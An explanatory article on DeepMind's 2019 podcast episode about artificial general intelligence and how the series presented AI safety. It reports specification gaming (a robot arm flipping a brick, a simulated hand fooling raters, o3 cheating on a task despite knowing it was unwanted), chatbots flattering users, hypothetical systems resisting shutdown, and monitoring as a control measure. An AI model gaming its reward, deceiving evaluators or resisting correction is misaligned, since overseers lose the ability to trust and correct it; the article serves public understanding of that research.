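# "Towards the future" (2019): DeepMind's podcast episode on artificial general intelligence, and how the series presented AI safety

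## The episode, its speakers and the series it belongs to

"Towards the future" is the seventh of eight episodes in the first season of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, in which the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry interviews people who work at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. DeepMind released the 26-minute episode on 10 September 2019. Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), the page of notes for the episode, gives its subject as the attempt to build "a general purpose learning system", one that can learn to solve a broad range of problems without anyone teaching it how. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people can.

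DeepMind had aimed to build AGI from the start. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and he already believed that AGI was achievable, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). In the last episode of the season, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, he told Fry that investors were hard to persuade because the founders were offering a general-purpose technology with no clear product in mind. European venture capitalists wanted ten times their money back within three to five years, so the founders looked for Silicon Valley billionaires who might wait ten or twenty years for a thousandfold return. Hassabis later sold the company to Google, as the host of Huge Conversations recounts.

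In 2019 he told Fry that DeepMind combined the pace of a start-up with the long horizons of a university department, and he measured its success partly by papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Its best-known result was AlphaGo, which by DeepMind's account was the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go. It also had projects on eye disease, protein structure and the energy use of data centres. This work was impressive but narrow, and far short of DeepMind's stated aim.

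Much of the game-playing work relied on reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A program learning the arcade game Space Invaders plays repeatedly and gradually favours the moves that led to more reward in earlier games. Hassabis gave Fry an unusual reason for pursuing this method. Reinforcement learning came out of engineering and operations research, but in the 1990s scientists discovered that the brain also uses a form of it. Since the brain is a general intelligence, he argued, reinforcement learning could plausibly be one component of an artificial one, so a laboratory should keep working on it when early attempts fail. This is a decent argument for persistence, but a weaker one for believing that any particular version of the method will work or that reinforcement learning will be enough.

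Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend, and a system can be very capable without being aligned. DeepMind's idea for data centres was to have AI recommend settings that would lower the energy bill. A hypothetical system rewarded only for lower electricity use could earn a high reward by switching off the servers, which nobody wants.

### How DeepMind made the series

Fildes and Christie (2019), two members of DeepMind's staff, introduced the podcast that August in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*. They explained that people at science festivals and public talks kept asking the company the same questions, including whether AI is safe. The series was for listeners who were curious about AI and might have no technical background. Many of the interviewees had never spoken to the public about their work.

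They also thought that public discussion concentrated on what AI might lead to, both "the enormous potential and the risks to avoid", and rarely covered the daily work behind it. So they started from what AI researchers do all day. "Building safe AI" was on their list of topics, along with neuroscience, games and scientific applications. They set out to portray a working laboratory, and the season presents safety as one of the things people there work on.

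DeepMind commissioned the podcast, according to the credits in Google DeepMind's *Towards the future* (2019), the notes released with the audio. Whistledown produced it, and the company's *DeepMind* page lists Google as the client. Webby Awards' *DeepMind* listing credits the editor David Prest and the producer Dan Hardoon, both from Whistledown, and Fry as a freelance. It lists Jonathan Fildes, who co-wrote the launch post, as commissioner and executive producer for DeepMind.

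Fry came from outside DeepMind. She taught the mathematics of cities at University College London, presented programmes for the BBC and had written *Hello World*, a popular book about algorithms. Fildes and Christie wrote that she and the company had worked together for 12 months to choose the topics. Most of the people she interviewed were DeepMind employees. Fildes and Christie called this a practical decision that made recording easier and let them test their ideas. They asked listeners whether a future series should look beyond the company.

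The interview with Hassabis is a fair example of how this worked. Fry asked him whether publishing research gave away the company's competitive advantage, and whether DeepMind really meant to address every one of the world's problems. When he mentioned a private list of a dozen or two scientific problems that he hoped to solve, she told him to read it out. He laughed and declined, so she asked for some of it and got an answer about clean energy. Fry is a lively interviewer who pushes for answers, but the format lacks anyone with a rival view and the standing to press it, such as a researcher from another laboratory who thought DeepMind's approach mistaken.

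The season is therefore good evidence of how DeepMind wanted to explain itself in 2019 and of what its staff were willing to say in public, but poor evidence of how far other experts agreed with them. The words "No hype. No spin" in the show's later tagline, which Podnews' *Google DeepMind* page reproduces, are the company's own copy.

### Reach and reception

Few audience figures are available for the episode. DeepMind put the whole season on YouTube in March 2020, six months after it became available on podcast apps. A copy of the video's listing, Google DeepMind's *Towards the future*, shows an undated count of 9,832 views on a channel with 663,000 subscribers. That count is small for the channel, but it excludes the podcast apps, where most listeners presumably found the series.

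The reviews were warm and mostly about the series as a whole. Freethought Blogs' *New podcast recommendation* (2019) recommended it by 25 August, about two weeks before episode 7 came out. The most detailed review was AMS's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), on a blog of the American Mathematical Society (AMS). In it, the mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quinones praised the analogies and summarised her three favourite episodes, on neuroscience, applications outside the laboratory and ethics. She mentioned "Towards the future" only by title, in a closing list of the other episodes. It is a little surprising that the episode on the company's central ambition was not among her favourites, though one reviewer's choices don't prove much.

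DeepMind describes the first season as "award-nominated" in its publicity but doesn't name the award. The Webby Awards list two nominations for the show without specifying a season, so it is unclear whether DeepMind means these. Podnews gives the show an average rating of 4.9 from 1,563 listeners, but this covers all seasons together. KI-Campus, a German learning platform for AI, offers the series as a resource in its *DeepMind* entry.

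### The tour of the headquarters

Fry's guide in episode 7 was Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's Director of Research. He took her on what the company called a "whistle-stop tour" of its King's Cross headquarters and the research going on there, and described the journey towards a general-purpose learning system. The other speakers were Hassabis; Trevor Back, who was product manager for DeepMind's science research; and the research scientists Raia Hadsell and Murray Shanahan, who had both appeared in episode 4, on robotics.

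DeepMind published a transcript of its interview with Hassabis, but the only written records of episode 7 appear to be the show notes and the video description. They show who took part and what the episode was about, but not who said what.

The only remark that DeepMind put in writing is Kavukcuoglu's, about method. "A big part is trying to constrain the problem space," he told Fry. He said this involves writing down what the researchers want to do, making sure that the problem is challenging, and having good metrics to quantify the solution.

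The advice makes most sense given the size of the goal, since "intelligence" is too large a problem to work on directly. A team can work on Go, which has fixed rules and a winner at the end of every game, and which earlier programs could not play at professional level. If the new program wins more often than last month's, the team has made progress, at least on Go. Win rate is a good metric for Go, but it doesn't show whether the team has also made progress towards a general system, which is harder to judge.

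Kavukcuoglu was talking about specifying a research problem for colleagues, who know roughly what the project is for and can change a badly chosen target when they notice it. This differs from what alignment researchers call the specification problem, the difficulty of stating a goal so that achieving it also fulfils the intention behind it. In that problem, the specification is for the system in training, which has only the stated goal to go on, like the imaginary data-centre controller that earns its reward by turning everything off.

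When researchers train a program on a video game, they often use the score both to judge the program and as the reward it learns from. If the score is a bad stand-in for what they care about, the program learns the wrong thing and still scores well. Nothing in the published quotation suggests that Kavukcuoglu was making this point, and it would be a mistake to treat his remark as DeepMind's explanation of alignment.

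The season's two alignment researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, do not appear in the credits of "Towards the future", episode 7, even though alignment would matter most for AGI, the episode's subject. They speak instead in episode 4, "AI, Robot", which Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) describes as a visit to the robotics laboratory that also covers questions about using AI safely in the real world. Safety may still have come up in episode 7. DeepMind gave the video a "safety" hashtag, the reading list has entries on the risks of AI, and Hassabis set out his views on the subject at length a week later, in episode 8.

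Of the five speakers, Kavukcuoglu is now the most important to the company's daily work. In August 2026 he took over running Google DeepMind, as the laboratory is now called, including the development of its Gemini models. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Fry interviewed Kavukcuoglu again that November. In its introduction to the interview, Google DeepMind (2026) said that seven years earlier the company "was focused on specialized breakthroughs like AlphaGo and AlphaFold", its protein-structure system, and that Kavukcuoglu was now leading its work toward general-purpose intelligence.

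This fairly describes DeepMind's results in 2019, but it is hard to reconcile with what DeepMind told the public it was doing, since episode 7 was entirely about a general-purpose learning system. DeepMind's approach to building AGI changed more clearly. Hassabis had pitched the company to its first investors without a product, but by 2026 Kavukcuoglu was discussing with Fry why real-world products are essential to building AGI.

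## What the episode meant by general intelligence

DeepMind described the goal in episode 7 as a system that can learn to solve a broad range of problems. This description doesn't specify how broad the range must be or how well the system must perform. A listener who wanted a more exact answer had to turn to the seven items of further reading in the episode's notes.

Three of them are general introductions: an OpenAI overview of neural networks and recent progress in AI, a talk by Hassabis on the history and capabilities of AI, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook on the subject. Two more are by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg: a talk on measuring machine intelligence at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and a paper with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines machine intelligence mathematically.

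The other two items are about risk. Robert Wiblin wrote "Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence" for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises on careers that do good. He argued that machines more intelligent than people could well arrive this century, with either very good or disastrous results, and that researchers had little idea how to make such machines pursue human goals safely. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem.

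The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Hassabis and Legg both signed them. One of the 23 principles is that designers should make sure the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values. Others are that people should not assume any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, should plan against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and should apply strict safety and control measures to systems that improve or copy themselves. The principles don't include methods for doing any of this, and nobody enforces them. A listener who followed both links would have found much more worry about AGI than in the episode's own description.

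### The Legg and Hutter measure

Hutter supervised Legg's doctorate, and they published their definition in 2007, three years before Legg helped to found DeepMind. In words, they take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything the agent has seen and done so far. An environment, $\mu$, is whatever the agent acts on, such as a maze or a game of Go against a fixed opponent. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the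 environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sign $\sum$ means adding up over every environment in $E$, and the result, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. The weights have to shrink somehow, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

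Suppose there are only two environments, one with complexity 2 and weight 1/4, the other with complexity 5 and weight 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B expects 0.6 and 0.9.

- A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.23.
- B scores 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32, or about 0.18.

So A counts as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average (0.75 against 0.5) and A is nearly useless in the complex environment. Many people would call B more general.

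One objection to the measure is that nobody can compute it. Finding a program that simulates an environment is often easy, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter one exists. The usual reply is that a definition can be useful without being a practical test. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness also found a way to approximate the score. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, treated each as an environment and ran several agents in them. Short programs come up more often by chance, so this sampling weights the environments roughly correctly without calculating $K$. The more sophisticated learning agents scored higher than the simpler ones, and an agent acting at random scored lowest, which is the order one would hope for from such a measure.

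A harder objection to answer is that complexity depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the shortest program. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but even a few bits can matter a lot. If another language lowered the second environment's complexity from 5 to 3 and left the first at 2, A would score about 0.24 and B about 0.26, reversing their ranking.

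Jan Leike, one of the season's two alignment researchers, proved a much stronger result with Hutter in 2015. For any computable agent, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such machines are contrived, and defenders of the measure reply that one should use a simple, natural machine. This is reasonable in practice, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural. A single score therefore means little, though a ranking of agents has some value if it holds across many ordinary programming languages.

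### Why a high score says nothing about good goals

In this measure, the environment sets the rewards, and the agent scores by collecting them, whatever they are for. One simulated hospital might reward the agent for every patient who recovers, and a copy might reward it for every patient who dies. The two programs are almost the same length, so the environments have almost the same weight. An agent that pursues the reward in both will outscore an otherwise identical agent that refuses to harm patients. This isn't a mistake in Legg and Hutter's work, since they were trying to define intelligence, but it means a system could score very highly and still be dangerous. Choosing a reward that captures what people want is a separate task, known as the specification problem.

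People at DeepMind disagreed about how much the choice of reward mattered for reaching AGI. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an exchange from the second season, in 2022. David Silver, who had co-written the paper *Reward is Enough*, believed that reinforcement learning alone might lead to AGI. Raia Hadsell, one of the speakers in "Towards the future", wondered where the reward would come from, since it was hard to imagine a single reward that would drive a system to learn everything else. Silver replied that almost any reward might do if the environment was complex enough. If he was right, the choice of goal matters more for safety, because almost any goal, including a bad one, could produce a highly capable system. One reader of the post complained that Silver did not seem to be thinking about misaligned AI at all.

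Legg has since described ethics as something to engineer alongside intelligence. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a later episode of the podcast, he told Fry that AI systems should reason through difficult moral choices step by step, as a careful person would, while people monitor the reasoning. He thought such a system could in principle become more ethical than people because it would apply its principles more consistently. He added that someone has to check whether the written reasoning reflects the system's actual goals. The proposal depends on that check, since a system with bad goals could also reason well about ethics.

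### Hassabis's definition and his signs of progress

In episode 8, Fry asked Hassabis what he meant by AGI. He said that there was no agreed definition, but that he and Legg thought of it as a system capable of a wide range of tasks. According to DeepMind's transcript, he said a human-level system would manage "the full spectrum of cognitive tasks that humans can" at least as well as humans do.

This definition is easier to use than the Legg and Hutter measure because it covers only things people do. It also sets a threshold, whereas their measure gives a continuous score. But it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with, and matching a typical person at physics is much easier than matching Einstein.

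The term was vague from the start. Legg told Fry in 2025 that he had meant it as the name of a field of study when he suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name for the old dream of thinking machines. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a thing that needed a definition. Legg said perhaps he should have given one. After suggesting the term, he learned that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.

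Hassabis called the question of when the work would be finished philosophical, but he gave Fry some signs to look for: a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, natural conversation, and the ability to learn abstract concepts. In 2019 he thought AI was "nowhere near" these abilities.

AI systems can clearly hold natural conversations now. Hassabis seems to have dropped this as a sign of general intelligence early, because when Fry asked him a similar question in 2022, he named a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, and a system that comes up with its own problem to solve.

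AI systems have made Nobel-level discoveries at least in mathematics, where they had solved famous open problems by late 2026, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The best-known case in a science that has one is more ambiguous. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, but the committee honoured them for building a tool, whereas Hassabis had described a system that makes the discovery itself.

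Abstract concepts are the hardest to judge, because he gave no test for them. A system that proves new theorems must handle abstractions well in some sense, but in December 2025 Legg said that AI systems still failed at simple tasks, such as judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He also said they were poor at continual learning, or picking up new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. Hassabis, in a later interview, *How to Build the Future*, also listed continual learning as unsolved, along with long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory.

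Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, thinks the standard for AGI has risen. In an interview published in Chinese translation as Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he said many people would have called today's models AGI if they had seen them seven years earlier, when "Towards the future" came out. He too considers continual learning from real experience the main missing piece. Hassabis's signs were useful guesses about what would be hard, but most of them appeared before DeepMind was willing to say it had built AGI.

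### Legg's forecasts and the levels of AGI

In February 2022 Legg told Fry that he had always put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50-50, and that this still seemed reasonable. A month later Hassabis said he wouldn't be very surprised to see it within a decade or two.

The following year Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, a paper led by his colleague Meredith Ringel Morris. *Levels of AGI* replaced the single threshold with five levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult. The three higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately. It placed AlphaGo near the top of the narrow scale, while ChatGPT was only an emerging general system in 2023. The levels let people discuss progress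 without arguing over whether a system "is" AGI, although someone still has to decide which tasks count.

By December 2025 Legg was using a simpler scheme. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, and "full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He thought minimal AGI might be one to five years away and guessed "probably about two or so", or around the end of 2027. This is hard to compare with his 2022 forecast, which seems slightly later, because in 2022 he didn't separate minimal from full AGI. Hassabis gave a date of around 2030 in *How to Build the Future*.

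Legg also proposed a test. Researchers would first try the system on thousands of tasks for which they know how well people typically do, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do but the system can't, and they would be allowed to look inside the system. If they found nothing, Legg would call it AGI for most practical purposes.

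This differs greatly from the formula DeepMind recommended to listeners in 2019, which adds up rewards. Under that formula, strength in one environment can make up for weakness in another, so agent A can win while almost failing half of its tasks. Under the 2025 test, A would fail if a typical person could score above 0.1 in the complex environment. The newer test fits the ordinary meaning of "general" better, and it suits systems that Legg described as uneven, able to speak some 150 languages but struggling with a diagram.

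### Kavukcuoglu's return in November 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Fry's guide in episode 7, returned to the podcast on 19 November 2026 for an episode called "Gemini and the path to AGI". Google DeepMind listed among its subjects recursive self-improvement, or the use of AI systems to build better ones, which then help build their successors.

Kavukcuoglu said AI agents now control part of the computing power for developing future Gemini models and use it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. He said the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle in which AI would develop each new generation without people. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets.

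Ten days later, he sounded bolder in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases, with four Gemini 4 models released since October. The statements are compatible if he was using the term loosely in the interview. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is far from a cycle that runs without people. Google has not disclosed how much of the computing power the agents control or how much of the improvement comes from them, so outsiders can't tell how far along the process is.

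On the podcast, Kavukcuoglu also said that there will never be a benchmark for AGI, as Schock (2026) reports in *Deepmind: KI-Agenten forschen an Gemini mit*. He thinks the sign of AGI will be whether people are willing to leave decisions to AI products. This is surprising, because he told Fry in 2019 that good metrics were a big part of research, and it is hard to reconcile with the test that Legg had proposed on the same podcast eleven months earlier. Trust is also a poor measure of ability, because people may rely on a system that makes serious mistakes or refuse to rely on a good one.

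Others at Google doubt that AGI will be a single system. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that it may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The Legg and Hutter formula could still score such a society as one large agent, but the score would not show how the members influence each other, which matters a good deal for controlling them.

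The Asilomar principle on self-improving systems is now the item on the 2019 reading list most directly relevant to DeepMind's daily work. It calls for strict safety and control measures where self-improvement could lead to rapid gains. Kavukcuoglu made a much weaker commitment when he told the *Financial Times* that the company does not intend to give up human supervision completely.

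## How the season's safety researchers explained specification and alignment

Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and the software engineer Jackie Kay spoke to Fry in episode 4, "AI, Robot", which DeepMind released on 20 August 2019, three weeks before "Towards the future". The episode is set in the company's robotics laboratory, where robot arms were learning to pick up plastic bricks. DeepMind opened the episode notes by telling listeners to forget the "uncannily human-like" superintelligent robots of science fiction, because the reality is "more prosaic".

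Krakovna and Leike were research scientists. Leike led the agent alignment team, one of three in DeepMind's technical AGI group, according to the notes to his interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AIAP*. He had started as a theorist, with a doctorate under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, an idealised agent that would get the highest possible score on the Legg and Hutter measure but could never run on a real computer. He told the institute that AIXI appealed to him because one could prove things about it. By 2019 he had moved to experiments. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. She worked on how to stop AI systems causing damage while pursuing a goal, and kept a public list of cases in which systems had exploited badly stated goals.

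The description DeepMind posted with the *AI, Robot* video includes one remark by Leike, who wanted AI systems to do "something we actually wanted, not just what we said we wanted". This is a good one-line account of alignment for a lay listener. It also explains why the description mentions common sense, which people use to interpret clumsy instructions and a robot arm in training lacks.

### Three versions of a goal

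DeepMind's safety team had set out the problem more exactly a year earlier, in the 2018 blog post "Building safe artificial intelligence". Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and their colleagues distinguished three specifications. The ideal specification is what people really want, including everything they would never think to write down. The design specification is what its designers use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the goal that an observer would infer as the best explanation of the system's behaviour.

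For the imaginary data-centre controller, the ideal specification is to lower the energy bill while keeping every service running. The design specification rewards the controller for using less electricity, and the revealed specification is "keep the servers off".

Here the design doesn't match the ideal, because the engineers rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also fail when the design is sound. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be green. The robot may learn to approach green things, and then walk up to a green cupboard in a new building. Changing the reward function won't help, because it was already correct. The engineers need more varied training, or some way to find out what the robot has learned before they deploy it.

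Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's safe and robust AI team, thought that some gaps were unavoidable. He explained in June 2019 that programmers used to spell out how a system should behave, whereas in machine learning they specify what it should do, often through examples, and that description is "never complete, it's only partial". *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) compared his view of safety to bridge-building, where nobody leaves it to a special team to stop a bridge falling down because staying up is part of what makes it a bridge.

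The comparison with bridges holds for ordinary faults, but it is weaker when a system exploits a loophole in its goal. Everyone can tell when a bridge has collapsed, whereas the engineers' own measurements may record the exploit as a success.

### The brick that the arm turned over

The best example for a robotics laboratory comes from a 2017 paper by DeepMind's Ivaylo Popov and colleagues, not from the episode's published material. They wanted a simulated arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never stack two bricks by luck, so it would learn hardly anything from a reward for the finished stack alone. Engineers usually deal with this by adding rewards for partial progress. Popov's team included one for the height of the red brick's underside, which seems sensible because the underside has to rise for the brick to end up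 on top of another.

Suppose both bricks are 2 cm tall, and ignore the studs. The red brick's underside is at 0 cm when the brick sits on the table and at 2 cm when it sits on the blue brick. But the underside is also at 2 cm when the red brick lies upside down on the table. The reward is the same for both, and knocking a brick over is much easier than gripping it, lifting it and setting it down on a small target, so the arm learned to flip the brick.

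Krakovna, Leike and seven colleagues used this case in a 2020 blog post on specification gaming, which means behaviour that satisfies the stated goal while defeating its purpose. They pointed out that the learning algorithm had worked well, because it had found an easy way to get the reward. The same ability produces unexpected good solutions when the goal is right, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Better algorithms therefore also find more loopholes, so a reward function that was good enough for a weak system may fail with a strong one.

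Researchers can fix the brick reward by also requiring the red brick to be the right way up and directly above the blue one. This works because people care about only a few properties of a two-brick stack. A household robot would need far more requirements, and its owner would probably discover the missing ones through accidents.

Another approach avoids crude hints like the height of a brick. "Learning by playing", a DeepMind blog post from the episode's reading list, describes robots that practise simple general skills, such as moving an object, and get the main reward only for finishing the task. This removes some loopholes, though the final reward still has to be right.

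### Krakovna's work on side effects

Designers often fail to specify what the robot should leave alone. Wiblin and Harris give the example of a system that takes the quickest route between two points and, on the way, breaks a vase its designers never mentioned. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but then they would need one for lamps too.

Krakovna and her colleagues looked for a general penalty instead. Their method, relative reachability, compares the world after the robot's action with the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and penalises the robot for every situation it has put out of reach. Moving a chair brings a small penalty because the robot can move it back, but breaking the vase brings a large one because no later action can restore it.

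Choosing the right comparison is difficult. If the robot compares the present with the moment it was switched on, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test case, a robot near a sushi conveyor belt would prevent a customer from eating, because eating the sushi can't be undone. If the robot instead compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it may undo what it was rewarded for doing. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna's team avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

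They tested this in very small simulated worlds, where a computer can check which situations remain reachable. In a real kitchen, a robot would have to estimate this, and a poor estimate could make it either careless or too cautious to do anything useful.

Krakovna and Leike had also worked together on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of grid-based worlds in which the agent learns from a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the researchers really want. No such score exists outside the laboratory. In one world, the agent is supposed to run laps of a track and earns reward for crossing markers, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single marker. Standard learning algorithms often did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden score.

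### Learning the reward from people

Leike's main answer to the specification problem was reward modelling, which means learning the reward function from human judgements instead of writing it by hand. Before the series, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, he asked, "when we actually do build AGI, what would be the objective function?" He hoped that the buyer of a household robot could teach it what to do through simple feedback, without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

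The notes to episode 4 link to two blog posts, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, about the experiment that made this look practical. Paul Christiano, Leike and four colleagues from the two companies published it in 2017. Their system repeats three steps:

1. The agent tries things out, and a person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour, one or two seconds long. For each pair, the person picks the clip that looks closer to the goal.
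2. The reward model, a neural network, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour that the person picks.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare.

The formula in the second step turns predicted rewards into a predicted choice:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

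Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's observation and action at moment $t$. $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's estimate for that moment, and $\hat{P}$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. If the estimates add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted probability is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 73%. If the person then picks the second clip, training raises the estimates for the behaviour in that clip and lowers them for the other. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

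A person taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by making about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Very few people could write a formula for a backflip, though most can recognise one.

The method also failed in instructive ways. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of during training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies became extremely long. In another experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between it and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the people judging the clips approved. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

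The hand is more worrying than the brick because the people knew what they wanted and answered honestly, but could judge only what they could see. Reward modelling replaces a formula that may be wrong with human judgement, which is a big improvement when people can see what matters, but not much of one when they can't and may be fooled.

Leike and his colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge an AI system's work. Few people can tell whether a new computer chip is good, but one assistant could measure its speed, another its heat output, and a third could look for security flaws. The plan depends on work being easier to judge than to do, which is often true. But the assistants also need training, and their mistakes could pass to the systems they help train.

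The basic method soon became important well beyond robotics. Leike left for OpenAI, where he became head of alignment in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours. He and his colleagues there applied the method to language models, and in 2022 they found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model a hundred times larger without the training. ChatGPT and its successors used the same approach, and they have a problem similar to the deceptive hand. They can flatter users or agree with their mistakes, because people tend to rate such answers highly.

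### What listeners heard and what they could read

DeepMind's description of episode 4 mentions only robot arms, common sense and systems that "behave as intended", but the reading list is much broader. Besides the two posts on human preferences, its eleven entries include a *Wall Street Journal* article on AI's "existential threat", the Future of Life Institute's page on the risks and benefits of AI, a talk by the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, and *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

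Bostrom argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The flipped brick was the same kind of failure, but Popov's team could reset the simulation and try another reward, while Bostrom feared a system capable enough to prevent such a correction.

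DeepMind told listeners to forget superintelligent robots and then recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This is a little odd but not contradictory, because DeepMind was dismissing robots that resemble people, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on robots. Still, a listener who didn't open the links could easily have concluded that the danger itself was science fiction, when some of the researchers closest to the subject took it seriously.

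Critics of Bostrom often reply, probably correctly, that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would understand that nobody wanted paralysed faces. But a machine can understand an intention without acting on it, so the common sense that the robots of 2019 lacked is not enough to make it do what people want. There is now some direct evidence of this. In 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model cheated on a task, the evaluation organisation METR asked it whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions. It answered no ten times out of ten.

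### Dragan's episode and the 2025 safety plan

DeepMind was much more direct with its podcast audience five years later. On 28 August 2024 it devoted a whole episode, "AI Safety...Ok Doomer", to Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment. The blurb on the podcast app Metacast lists preventing "existential threats" among the main subjects instead of leaving it to the reading list. The suggested reading also changed, from books and talks about possible futures to the company's Frontier Safety Framework and its tests of models for dangerous capabilities.

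Before she joined the company, Dragan had worked on Leike's distinction between what people say and what they want. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper she co-wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence about the designer's wishes. If the designer wrote the function with grass and dirt paths in mind and the robot comes across lava, the robot should conclude that the function doesn't indicate how to treat lava, and keep away from it.

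In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Rohin Shah led it, and Krakovna, Legg and Dragan were among his co-authors. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes, and harm from interactions among many people and systems in which no single one is at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It traces misalignment to the same two gaps as the 2018 post, specification gaming and systems learning the wrong goal from a correct specification. The company's example of specification gaming is an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to get seats other people have already taken.

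The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. For instance, two copies of a model can point out flaws in each other's answers. This approach descends from Leike's recursive proposal. The second is to assume that the training may have failed, and so to monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't fully trust. Nothing in the published material for episode 4 resembles this second line. Adding it is sensible because nobody has shown that better rewards will be enough, but it also implies that the problem Leike described to Fry remains unsolved.

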